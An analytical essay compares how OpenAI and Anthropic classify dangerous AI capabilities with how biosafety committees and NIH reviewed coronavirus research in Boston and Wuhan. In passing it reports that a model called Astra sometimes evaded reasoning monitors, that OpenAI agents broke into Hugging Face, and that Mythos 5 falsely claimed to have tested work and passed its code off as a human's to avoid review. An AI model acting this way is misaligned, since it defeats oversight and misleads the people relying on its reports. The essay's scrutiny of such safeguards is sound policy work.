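The framework appears to require more drastic action. If a model is Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August 2026 it still described a revision as future work. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, and four days later it named Astra Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI can reasonably answer that the halt lasts only until the safeguards exist, but it also decides what those safeguards are and when they are good enough, so it controls how long the halt lasts.

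OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, so the highest level on the scale did not prevent a public release, but it did limit what the public could do with the model. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, users could ask for defensive work such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked them from creating attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and members of a programme for defenders were to get them later.

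OpenAI also reported a weakness in one of its safeguards, the monitors that check the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank that wants a public registry of dangerous AI capabilities, credits OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest. But the institute objects that OpenAI defined the scale and its "Critical" threshold, and also made the assessment.

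### Acting on proof or on doubt

A developer can add safeguards once it has shown that a model has crossed the threshold (a proof rule), or as soon as it cannot rule out that the model has (a precautionary rule). Under a proof rule, OpenAI could have waited until 1 September to tighten its controls on Astra, 25 days later than under a precautionary rule. The model was already in use inside the company during that time.

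Anthropic's policy has been largely precautionary since October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. That case gets harder to make as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's first threshold for automating AI research, which is roughly the ability to do a junior researcher's work. But Anthropic (2026) conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like." So it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

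The written rules often combine requirements for proof with precaution. OpenAI's staff start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before the formal decision. Under its current threshold for automated research, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling of progress, but it only has to find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling.

A developer that waits for proof of danger before strengthening safeguards may leave a dangerous model in use with weak ones, perhaps for months. This mistake is easy to make, because a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability might have passed with a more skilled tester. The developer may not discover the mistake until someone has used the model to do harm.

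Precaution that turns out to be unnecessary wastes money and time, and it can also reduce safety. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate efforts by businesses and agencies to fix their own security weaknesses. If Astra had been less capable than OpenAI feared, those defenders would have lost a useful tool unnecessarily. The monitors would also have interrupted the work of some customers with no interest in cybersecurity.

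A simple calculation shows why precaution can still be right. Suppose safeguards cost *C*, the model has crossed the threshold with probability *p*, and the safeguards would prevent a loss *L* if it has. The safeguards are worth having whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss would be a thousand times the cost, any chance above one in a thousand is enough. Safeguards sometimes fail, which raises the required probability, and nobody has a good estimate of *L* for a cyberattack that has never happened.

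The calculation also shows that the phrase "cannot rule out" is imprecise, because it gives no value for *p*. No test reduces *p* to zero, so a strict reading would put every new model at the highest level, and the level would soon stop distinguishing between models. Each developer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Biologists face the same problem with a new virus, and they place some agents at BSL-4 while the risk of transmission is unknown. But they can usually compare the virus with its relatives and lower the level when they have better data. Astra's provisional status worked in a similar way, except that better data confirmed the concern.

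### An internal AI review and a biosafety committee

Like an institutional biosafety committee, the Safety Advisory Group judges work done by colleagues, but it consists of company leaders and has no counterpart to the committee's two outside members. The group may ask for independent opinions but does not have to. Anthropic's outside reviewers can criticize a decision in public, which a community member of a biosafety committee rarely does, but they cannot vote against it. The trustees come closest to outside members, but their approval matters only when a decision involves comparison with competitors.

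Biosafety committees and AI companies differ more sharply on recusal. If AI companies applied the committees' rule, the chief executive could not approve the company's flagship model, and hardly any senior employee with shares could either. Even NIH's looser rule for private companies would exclude anyone who had worked on the model. Anthropic's outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there, but these restrictions do not apply to the two executives who make the decision.

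Biosafety committees also have an easier job because they can approve most hazardous experiments before work begins, when the investigator already knows which agent will be used. An AI developer learns what a model can do only by training it, and Astra already existed when OpenAI first suspected that it was Critical. Both companies require approval before release, but approval before training would have to rely on a forecast of what the model could do. OpenAI's separate reviews for research, employee and public use are a reasonable compromise because each comes before more people and systems are exposed to the model.

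A biosafety committee's minutes show the votes but little of the reasoning, whereas AI developers publish more of their reasoning but little about any votes. Astra's system card contains far more about the evidence than the February minutes of the Los Angeles veterans' committee contain about any virus. But OpenAI does not publish whether or how its advisory group voted, so the public would not know if some members had argued for a delay. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees must receive the uncut risk report, and the company may not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public, so dissent can become public if an employee is willing to speak up.

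The largest difference is that NIH can overrule a biosafety committee. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies to test Astra, but under its framework the company's leadership makes the final decision, using the agencies' findings as evidence. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is adequate.

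## Disputed containment in Boston and Wuhan

NIH can overrule a university's biosafety committee only if it knows about the work. In October 2022, an official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds infectious disease research, complained that Boston University had not told the institute about an experiment with a hybrid coronavirus. The university's committee and the city had both approved the experiment at BSL-3, and the dispute was mainly about who else should have reviewed it. Scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China studied some bat coronaviruses at BSL-2, and their critics think that level was too low.

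### A hybrid virus in Boston

The Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, spread worldwide in the winter of 2021–22 but caused milder disease than earlier variants. Most of its mutations are in the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. To find out whether the spike explained the milder disease, Chen, Kenney and colleagues gave an early strain of the virus the Omicron spike and compared this hybrid with the early strain and with Omicron (*Role of spike in the pathogenic and antigenic behavior of SARS-CoV-2 BA.1*, 2022).

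The researchers infected mice engineered to be highly susceptible and watched them for two weeks. The early strain killed all six mice that received it, the hybrid killed eight of ten, and Omicron killed none of ten. These counts include mice put down after losing a fifth of their weight. The researchers concluded that the main causes of Omicron's mildness lay outside the spike.

The Daily Mail then claimed in a headline that scientists had created a deadly new strain with an "80 percent kill rate" (quoted in Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). That figure is a very poor guide to the death rate in people. The early strain killed every mouse, but less than 5% of the patients who caught it are thought to have died, according to Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Discover New SARS-CoV-2 Weak Spot*.

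The university replied that the research had made the virus less dangerous. The mouse deaths alone are weak evidence for this. If the hybrid and the early strain were equally deadly and two of the sixteen mice survived, both survivors would be in the hybrid's larger group 37.5% of the time. There is better evidence in the animals' symptoms, which were significantly worse with the early strain. The hybrid also produced fewer infectious particles in cell cultures. So the hybrid was probably milder than the early strain, though perhaps not by much. It was far deadlier to mice than Omicron.

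### Who had to review it

The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission both approved the research, according to *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022) in The Brink, the university's own research magazine. The city's approval was additional outside review that NIH's rules do not require. Staff worked in BSL-3 rooms behind a series of interlocked doors.

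The federal government had a separate policy, the 2017 P3CO framework, for experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen. Research funded by the US health department, which includes NIH, needed extra review if scientists could "reasonably anticipate" that it would make a potential pandemic pathogen more virulent or transmissible. The funding agency first had to identify such a project and refer it to a committee that the department convened. The committee's review then guided the funding decision. Unlike a biosafety committee, which sets the conditions for an experiment, this review could lead the government to refuse funding.

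Emily Erbelding, who directed NIAID's division of microbiology and infectious diseases, told the news site Stat that the university should have come to the institute beforehand, and that NIAID would have wanted to discuss exactly what the scientists planned (quoted in The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research*). If the plan had met the policy's definition, NIAID could have sent it to the department's committee. Erbelding did not claim that the experiment met the definition.

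The university said it had not told NIAID because it had paid for the experiments itself, and NIAID's money had only helped to develop the tools. It also said that the experiments had involved no gain of function, meaning that they had not made the virus more dangerous. The team's director was less definite about the rules, saying "It is a murky world," Offord reports in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

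An NIH spokesperson partly supported the university's first reason, saying that NIAID had neither reviewed nor funded the experiments, according to GBH News' *Boston University defends COVID-19 research, calling criticism inaccurate* (2022). If that is right, a policy on funded research probably did not require the university to notify NIAID.

Even direct funding might not have settled the matter. Zimmer and Mueller report that the guidance is vague about what scientists must disclose after an agency approves their proposal, and that officials do not generally apply it to experiments scientists think of later. A grant application written before scientists first documented Omicron in November 2021 could not have mentioned an Omicron hybrid.

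NIH's rules on altered genetic material applied to the experiment no matter who paid for it, but the federal pandemic pathogen policy covered only government-funded research. A university could therefore run the same experiment outside that policy by changing who paid for it.

### More dangerous than which virus?

The university's second reason, that there was no gain of function, depends on the virus chosen for comparison.

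| The hybrid's properties | Compared with an early strain | Compared with Omicron |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in mice | 8 of 10, against 6 of 6 | 8 of 10, against 0 of 10 |
| Infectious virus in the lungs after two days | Less | 30 times as much |
| Escape from vaccine antibodies | Much greater | About the same |

Mohsan Saeed, who led the study, compares the hybrid with the early strain, which supplied all but one of its about 30 proteins. He told Boston University's writers that scientists traditionally compare a hybrid with its "backbone", the virus that supplies most of it. The convention makes scientific sense because it isolates the effect of the part that changed.

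For public safety, Omicron, the virus already in circulation, may be the better comparison. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* quotes the concern that the hybrid evaded many antibodies but was more pathogenic than Omicron. If the mouse results carried over to people, an infected laboratory worker could have brought home a virus with Omicron's resistance to vaccines and much of the early strain's severity. The mouse experiments did not measure whether the hybrid would have spread between people as well as Omicron did, and if it spread less well, it might have died out.

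Even the comparison with the early strain only partly supports the university. The hybrid was less virulent, but antibodies from vaccinated people were about 11 times weaker against it than against an early American strain. Whether this resistance counts as a gain of function depends on whether the rule covers only virulence and transmission, as the 2017 policy did, or also resistance to vaccines.

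Reviewers would also have had to decide what the scientists could "reasonably anticipate" before they had any results. A careful reviewer could have foreseen two outcomes. Saeed's team reasoned that if the spike made Omicron mild, a hybrid with the same spike should be mild too. But they ran the experiment because they did not know whether the spike was responsible. If it was not, the obvious prediction was a hybrid that kept the early strain's virulence and gained Omicron's escape from antibodies, which is roughly what they got.

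The government had not said how likely a bad outcome had to be. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no clear standard for the phrase, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group critical of this research.

Other scientists had read the policy as Boston University did. Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had co-authored a study that summer that tested similar hybrids on mice. The FDA told CBS News that its internal committees had approved the work and that it was not the kind that needed the extra federal review. This makes Boston University's reading look less unusual, but it is not independent confirmation because the FDA was also judging its own research.

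The choice of comparison also affected one of the university's safeguards, a promise that its scientists would stop immediately and report it if there was any evidence of a gain of function. The mouse deaths gave them no reason to stop with the early strain as the baseline, but the first few would have been enough with Omicron as the baseline. Such a stopping rule is only useful if someone fixes the baseline in advance, preferably someone other than the scientists, who have an interest in finishing the experiment.

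### How NIH's questions turned to grants

NIH told GBH News that it was examining whether the research met its standards for review. On 20 October, Lauer (2022), the NIH official in charge of research at outside institutions, wrote to the university, asking only about the acknowledgements in the scientists' preprint. The scientists had listed five NIH grants there, and he wanted to know how those grants related to the experiments. He asked the university to use its professional judgement about whether the scientists should have cited them, and gave it five days to reply.

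Waters (2022), the university's vice president for research, replied on the last day. She thought the scientists had been right to cite two grants, which had bought shared laboratory instruments, but wrong to cite the other three. One had helped create the platform the team used to make its variants of the virus, another had supported related work at the Cleveland Clinic's research centre in Florida, and the third had supported a set of human cells. The team had used the products of all three, but Waters argued that the experiments did not arise directly from the grants or fall within their scope.

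This was a defensible reading of NIH's guidance. Scientists should cite a grant if it supported the experiments or if the work is clearly linked to the grant's aims, and the first grant was for studying a different viral protein. A narrow reading does little harm when only acknowledgements are at issue, but it would also let a laboratory develop its tools with federal money and then pay for the riskiest experiment itself, without federal review. NIH left the judgement to the university, which had the most to gain from a narrow reading.

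Neither letter discussed containment, the mice or whether the hybrid was an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The exchange ended with the university promising to correct the acknowledgements and give its researchers clearer guidance on citing grants. It did not answer Erbelding's question of whether the federal committee should have seen the experiment.

*Nature* published the finished paper in January 2023 (Achenbach 2023, *Coronavirus ‘chimera’ made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly*). In *Spike and nsp6 are key determinants of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1 attenuation*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2023) found that changes to the spike and to a second protein, nsp6, were together enough to reproduce Omicron's mildness. This result was more useful than the preprint's because knowing what weakens a virus can help people design vaccines. A federal review would have had to weigh that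 benefit against the danger, which the university's biosafety committee was not set up to do for the whole country.

Gillum and Vogel (2022) see the uproar in Boston as a sign of a larger problem. Every few years, they write, a newly published experiment exposes a lack of proper review. They argue that each institution has to interpret federal policy for itself, with no standard procedure for internal review and no agreed definition of a biosafety officer's job. Biosafety staff who want advice on a difficult project have no public directory of colleagues who have handled similar ones, so they must find these colleagues themselves and hope they will share what they know. Gillum and Vogel want the government to fund studies of how institutions have applied the policies over the past two decades, instead of clarifying the rules after each scandal.

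The federal review has left few cases to study. NIAID referred only three projects in the policy's first five years, according to U.S. Right to Know's account of the government audit. Some reviews did affect funding. The health department's public list, ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, includes an influenza project referred in 2019 that the government funded except for its enhanced-pathogen portions. The government also declined to fund a project referred in 2024 that consisted mainly of such work. Three referrals might mean that very few experiments are this dangerous, or that NIAID missed some. Finding out would require reviewing a sample of the projects NIAID did not refer.

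### BSL-2 in Wuhan

The Wuhan dispute is about the biosafety level at which staff handled coronaviruses. Shi Zhengli said in 2020 that her laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did its coronavirus research at both BSL-2 and BSL-3. The American scientists Ralph Baric and Ian Lipkin, who have both worked on coronaviruses, have objected that BSL-2 is too low for live bat coronaviruses that might infect people. They repeated the objection about work the institute published in 2025. The institute's defenders say that nobody had shown these viruses to cause human disease, and that the institute followed the norms of the time in handling them.

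Both sides can accept the same facts about a virus and still disagree about its safety level, because they handle missing facts differently. A scientist who relies on a virus's record of harm will assign a newly found bat coronavirus a low safety level because it has no such record, while one who relies on its relatives will assign a higher level because the coronavirus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak killed people. American guidance has no single answer, but it does not classify unlisted agents as harmless by default.

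The case for BSL-2 is stronger for sorting bat samples than for growing live virus in quantity or building hybrids to see whether they can enter human cells. Most viruses in a bat will never infect a person, and a laboratory that had to treat every sample as a lethal respiratory virus would examine far fewer of them, at much greater cost. NIH already distinguishes between tasks in this way for HIV, and a similar rule would have addressed much of the objection without sending every sample to BSL-3.

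The claim that a virus is not a proven human pathogen also weakens as the research succeeds. If an experiment shows that a bat virus can infect human cells, the laboratory has good reason to raise the level for the next experiment, but staff have already done the first one at the lower level. A laboratory choosing BSL-2 therefore has to predict what the experiment might reveal. Boston's scientists also had to predict how dangerous their hybrid would be, but they were already working at BSL-3 when it proved deadlier than Omicron.

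As in Boston, part of the argument was about definitions. NIH had funded some of the Wuhan research through EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, during a U.S. government moratorium on certain gain-of-function research. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* recounts that Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, and Anthony Fauci, who headed NIAID, each told Congress that the experiments did not meet the moratorium's definition of covered research. Even if they were right, that would not make BSL-2 adequate, because an experiment outside the moratorium can still need better containment.

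Whether the level was adequate is also a separate question from where COVID-19 came from. Some people believe the virus escaped from the Wuhan institute, and others that it passed naturally from animals to humans. U.S. Right to Know itself acknowledges that neither hypothesis has been proven. If the virus came from an animal market, choosing BSL-2 could still have been reckless, even if it happened to do no harm. If it came from the institute, investigators would still have to establish whether the accident happened in a BSL-2 room, in a BSL-3 room or while staff were collecting samples from bats.

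### What other rules would have changed

Under its 2026 draft policy, NIH would itself decide the containment for some new agents, regardless of who funded the research, so Boston University could no longer claim an exemption because it used its own money. NIH also names chimeras, or hybrids, as an example of novel agents. But a committee would have to ask NIH for a level only if the federal manual gives none, and the university could have argued that its hybrid was simply another SARS-CoV-2 virus with a known level. If NIH had decided the case, it might well have chosen BSL-3, the level at which the work was already done. Boston's critics wanted someone to decide whether the experiment should happen at all, which is a separate decision from setting its containment level.

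A federal decision would have mattered more in Wuhan, where the level was in dispute, but a gap in the draft might have exempted the same research. The draft requires committees to consult NIH about "emerging, novel, or zoonotic biological agents", but defines a biological agent as one that causes human disease. Read literally, this excludes a bat virus that nobody is known to have caught, which is the case that worries Baric and Lipkin. The draft defines "zoonotic" more broadly, requiring only a reasonable suspicion that the agent can pass to people, so NIH may not have intended the exclusion. NIH could remove the doubt by extending the duty to consult to any virus closely related to a known human pathogen.

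A requirement to notify the funder would have changed the Boston case most. NIAID would have discussed the experiment before the scientists made the hybrid, and the university could have received a written answer and avoided a public dispute. The rule would need a simple trigger, such as any planned hybrid of a potential pandemic pathogen. If scientists had to notify NIAID only of experiments they considered a gain of function, the Boston scientists would, in good faith, not have reported theirs.

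Notifying a funder does less good when the funder sees no problem. According to U.S. Right to Know, an NIH committee let the Wuhan experiments go ahead despite concerns, so the funder had at least some warning. A funding agency wants its research to succeed, so it may be a poor judge of whether to stop it. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before the Senate in 2024, would have created a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board, according to the Congressional Research Service.

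Another way to avoid the funding problem is to base the rule on the virus. Federal select agent regulations, quoted in reader comments on Gillum and Vogel's article, already do this for one kind of coronavirus hybrid. Nobody may add virulence factors from the original SARS virus to SARS-CoV-2 without the health secretary's approval, whoever funds the work. The Boston team combined two variants of SARS-CoV-2, so the rule did not apply. Its narrow wording makes it easy to follow, but officials have to think of each dangerous combination before a scientist does.

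The government has since rewritten the pandemic pathogen policy once and ordered a second rewrite. The first replacement, published in May 2024, would have closed one of the gaps in the Boston case because it covered the whole life of a project, not just the proposal. It still applied only to research that federal agencies fund or sponsor. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that told officials to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, and ended it for such research in countries of concern, including China. NIH's hold on such research is still in place.

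Withdrawing money from foreign laboratories is simpler than inspecting them. NIH had already tried to arrange an inspection in July 2020, when Lauer, who would later write to Boston, suspended EcoHealth's grant and asked Daszak to have an outside team inspect the Wuhan institute. He wanted the inspectors to focus particularly on whether staff had possessed SARS-CoV-2 before December 2019, according to U.S. Right to Know's *How Fauci’s inner circle shielded the Wuhan Institute of Virology’s U.S. collaborator*. NIH was asking an American nonprofit to get inspectors into a Chinese government laboratory, and NIH's only leverage was the suspended grant.

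Inspectors could not have settled the dispute over BSL-2, although they might have learned something about the pandemic's origin. They could have checked whether the safety cabinets worked and whether staff used them. But Shi had openly said the work was done at BSL-2, and her critics objected to that level even if her staff followed every rule for it. Inspectors can enforce a standard only after someone with authority over the laboratory has set one, and NIH had authority in Wuhan only while it provided funding.

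## Disputed classifications of AI models

Boston University and its critics argued over which federal rules covered an experiment. AI developers and their critics have had similar arguments, usually over rules the developers wrote themselves. The disputes below took place between August 2025 and September 2026 and involve OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which makes the Grok models. In each dispute, no one outside the company could change the model's level.

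### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but chose the higher level as a precaution. The dispute was about the safeguards that should have come with that level.

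OpenAI's framework calls for special protections when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, in case the model deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without these protections. California had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January, so the alleged breach of the framework would also violate state law.

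OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

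Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove its claim about autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped the benchmarks for completing tasks without help. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since a model can beat all its competitors and still be unable to work alone for long.

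A better objection is that OpenAI applied two standards of proof to one model. It treated doubt as enough reason to raise the model's cybersecurity level, but left out the safeguards for autonomy because the model had not demonstrated that ability. OpenAI could not measure autonomy definitively either, so the same caution would have led it to add those safeguards.

OpenAI also published its explanation of the rule in the system card for the model whose release relied on it. OpenAI may always have intended the rule that way, but a company that explains its rules on release day can choose an explanation that suits the release. Universities do not have this option, because they cannot clarify the NIH Guidelines in their own applications.

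California's Attorney General could have pursued the matter, with possible penalties in the millions of dollars, but the office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The break-in made those safeguards look more important, but it does not prove that a model released in February had long-range autonomy.

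Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project made a new complaint in September, this time about missing risk assessments. In a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had promised to rate every new model from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The group found no such ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's Romanian summary of the story, *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*.

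OpenAI said that it complied with the law, that it still assessed its models under the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document showed how those practices fitted regulators' requirements. This answer is reasonable for cybersecurity, where OpenAI had publicly rated Astra Critical, but not for loss of control, because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for it.

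### Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic announced one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with some of those safeguards removed. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns giving people with basic technical training help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns the development of new ones.

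In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 "near the border". It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning give them help beyond what they could get without the model.

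Anthropic could make both statements because of its definition of CB-2, which it had changed two weeks earlier. *CB Threat Models*, which summarizes Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is the source of the older wording here.

| | Before 26 May 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | Significantly help | Replace the expertise of one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
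| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much harm the weapon could do | Far more than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | As much as COVID-19, or more |

The new definition makes the threshold harder to reach by requiring the model to replace an expert, where previously it only had to help. It also makes the threshold easier to reach in one respect, because the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. Under the old definition, Anthropic's statement about significant uplift would have left open only whether the weapon could do that much damage. The statement is not enough to meet the new definition, because a team can get a great deal of help from a model and still need an expert.

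The old wording might have led to the same result, since Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview to be below that threshold too, but the result would have been much harder to defend. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Replacing "help" with "substitute for" is a larger change than that word suggests.

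There was still a good case for the change. Expert teams get significant help from search engines and ordinary scientific software, so a threshold based on help may not distinguish a dangerous model from a useful one. Anthropic also set a fixed baseline, which the Boston scientists and their critics never agreed on. Anthropic compares what a team can do using the model with what the team could have done using only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each new model with a slightly weaker predecessor and never find much uplift.

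The timing is harder to defend, because by late May Anthropic presumably knew roughly what Mythos 5 could do, and it then judged the model by a definition it had just rewritten.

### Did Mythos 5 replace the specialists?

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed defences against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

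If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result is consistent with the model having eliminated the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to show that it did. The 72.5 days is also an estimate rather than a measurement of teams that worked without the model.

Other evidence suggested that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic reported that the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and that it carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a biological attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory before the release, so it did not know whether even the promising ones would work.

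The evidence on Mythos 5 was mixed, so its classification depended on what Anthropic assumed when it was unsure. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it assumed that it had. It was also unsure about CB-2, the higher threshold, but assumed that the model had not crossed it. If Anthropic had applied the CB-1 rule in both cases, it would have treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-2.

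Although Fable 5 was judged not to have reached CB-2, Anthropic took many of the measures for its public release that it plans for a model that does. It added filters that pass requests for advanced biology research to a weaker model, and began a programme to give vetted researchers access to Fable 5's full abilities.

The classification mattered more for security. For models at CB-2, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. Anthropic admitted that a determined and highly capable state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for instance by theft. If the company had declared that the model had reached CB-2, it would have had to state in its next risk report whether it met its own recommendation, and it would have been hard to claim that it did.

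Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

### Drastically faster, but not twice as fast

Two statements Anthropic made in September 2026 about the pace of AI research appear to contradict each other. Its card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of progress, so the model had not crossed the automated research threshold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that progress had become "drastically faster".

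Both statements can be true. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in Anthropic's example, a year at one and a half times that rate would bring a 27-fold gain. Most people would call that drastically faster, but it is well short of the 81-fold gain that counts as double the rate.

The cause of the progress matters too, so a doubling would not count if it happened because the company had bought far more computing power. In July Anthropic also ruled on a harder case, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or slows because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic decided that such a model would not have crossed the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect AI progress that reinforces itself and keeps accelerating. Amodei could therefore believe that AI had doubled the pace compared with a world without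 it, and the official finding would still stand.

This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it requires Anthropic's researchers to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. They then have to estimate how much of any difference is due to AI.

For Mythos 5 in June, one of two findings Anthropic relied on was that the model, despite heavy use inside the company, did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. In examples of failures that Anthropic published, the model reported that it had tested work from end to end when it had not, and it once tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These failures are good reasons not to let it run a laboratory alone. They are weaker evidence of how much it speeds up work, because an unreliable assistant can still make a supervised team much faster.

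The other finding concerned the speed of progress. Anthropic tracks its models on a capability index, and Mythos 5 was above the historical trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. If each model were speeding up the development of the next, the gap should have grown. This is better evidence, but it takes several models to establish a trend, and Anthropic will already be using those models by then. In July, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5, finding that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not dramatically accelerated progress.

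Outsiders have seen some of the evidence. Anthropic said that METR's tests of Mythos 5 were consistent with the company's conclusion. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the same risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave it a nonpublic document for that review, with an internal critique of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of faster research. METR could compare these with its own measurements of how long a task Claude models can complete. METR saw much more than the public does, but Anthropic chose what to include in the document.

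Some critics accept Anthropic's conclusions but object to how it reaches them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model with ASL-3 safeguards, but that its process was "breaking down" and was not on track to get the next major model right reliably. A process that depends on impressions works while a model is far from the threshold. If Anthropic now thinks progress is much faster than before, outsiders would learn more from an estimate of how much faster, with a margin of error, than from either of the September statements.

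### Nothing to examine at Google and xAI

By August 2025 four companies had said their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, compared the evidence they gave for their safeguards. In the post's assessment, the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI was decent but incomplete. Google DeepMind published almost no information about the safeguards on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and did not specify that it used filters to block dangerous answers. xAI said it had "filters" but not what they did or how well they worked.

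xAI was also late. It released Grok 4 in July and announced only in August that the model might have dangerous abilities and needed safeguards, so people could use it for weeks before they learned this. The company claimed that its security could stop a motivated thief who did not work for a government. The blog found this very implausible, and xAI gave no evidence for it.

The blog's strongest evidence against xAI's filters was that the model answered direct requests about how to make a nerve agent. But as the blog acknowledged, the filters might have been narrow and still effective against the worst weapons. An outsider could not tell whether xAI had deliberately allowed these answers or its filters had failed to block them.

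The scorecard is one critic's judgment. The blog had also criticized Anthropic and OpenAI, arguing that neither they nor Google had shown that their previous models lacked dangerous abilities. But Anthropic and OpenAI had at least published something on safeguards that readers could criticize. No American regulator could demand more from Google or xAI, because California's law was not yet in force.

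### Which disputes could an outsider settle?

The disputes were mainly about four different things, and an outside body would need different powers for each.

| Dispute | Mainly about | What an outside body would need | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and xAI's safeguards | Disclosure | The power to demand a report | Whether the classification was right |
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and its missing risk ratings | Compliance | The frameworks as they stood on release day, and internal records | Whether the frameworks were strict enough |
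| Anthropic's CB-2 threshold | Wording | Authority over the definition | How to judge a borderline model |
| Anthropic's automated research threshold | Evidence | Internal data on the pace of research | How fast progress would have been without AI |

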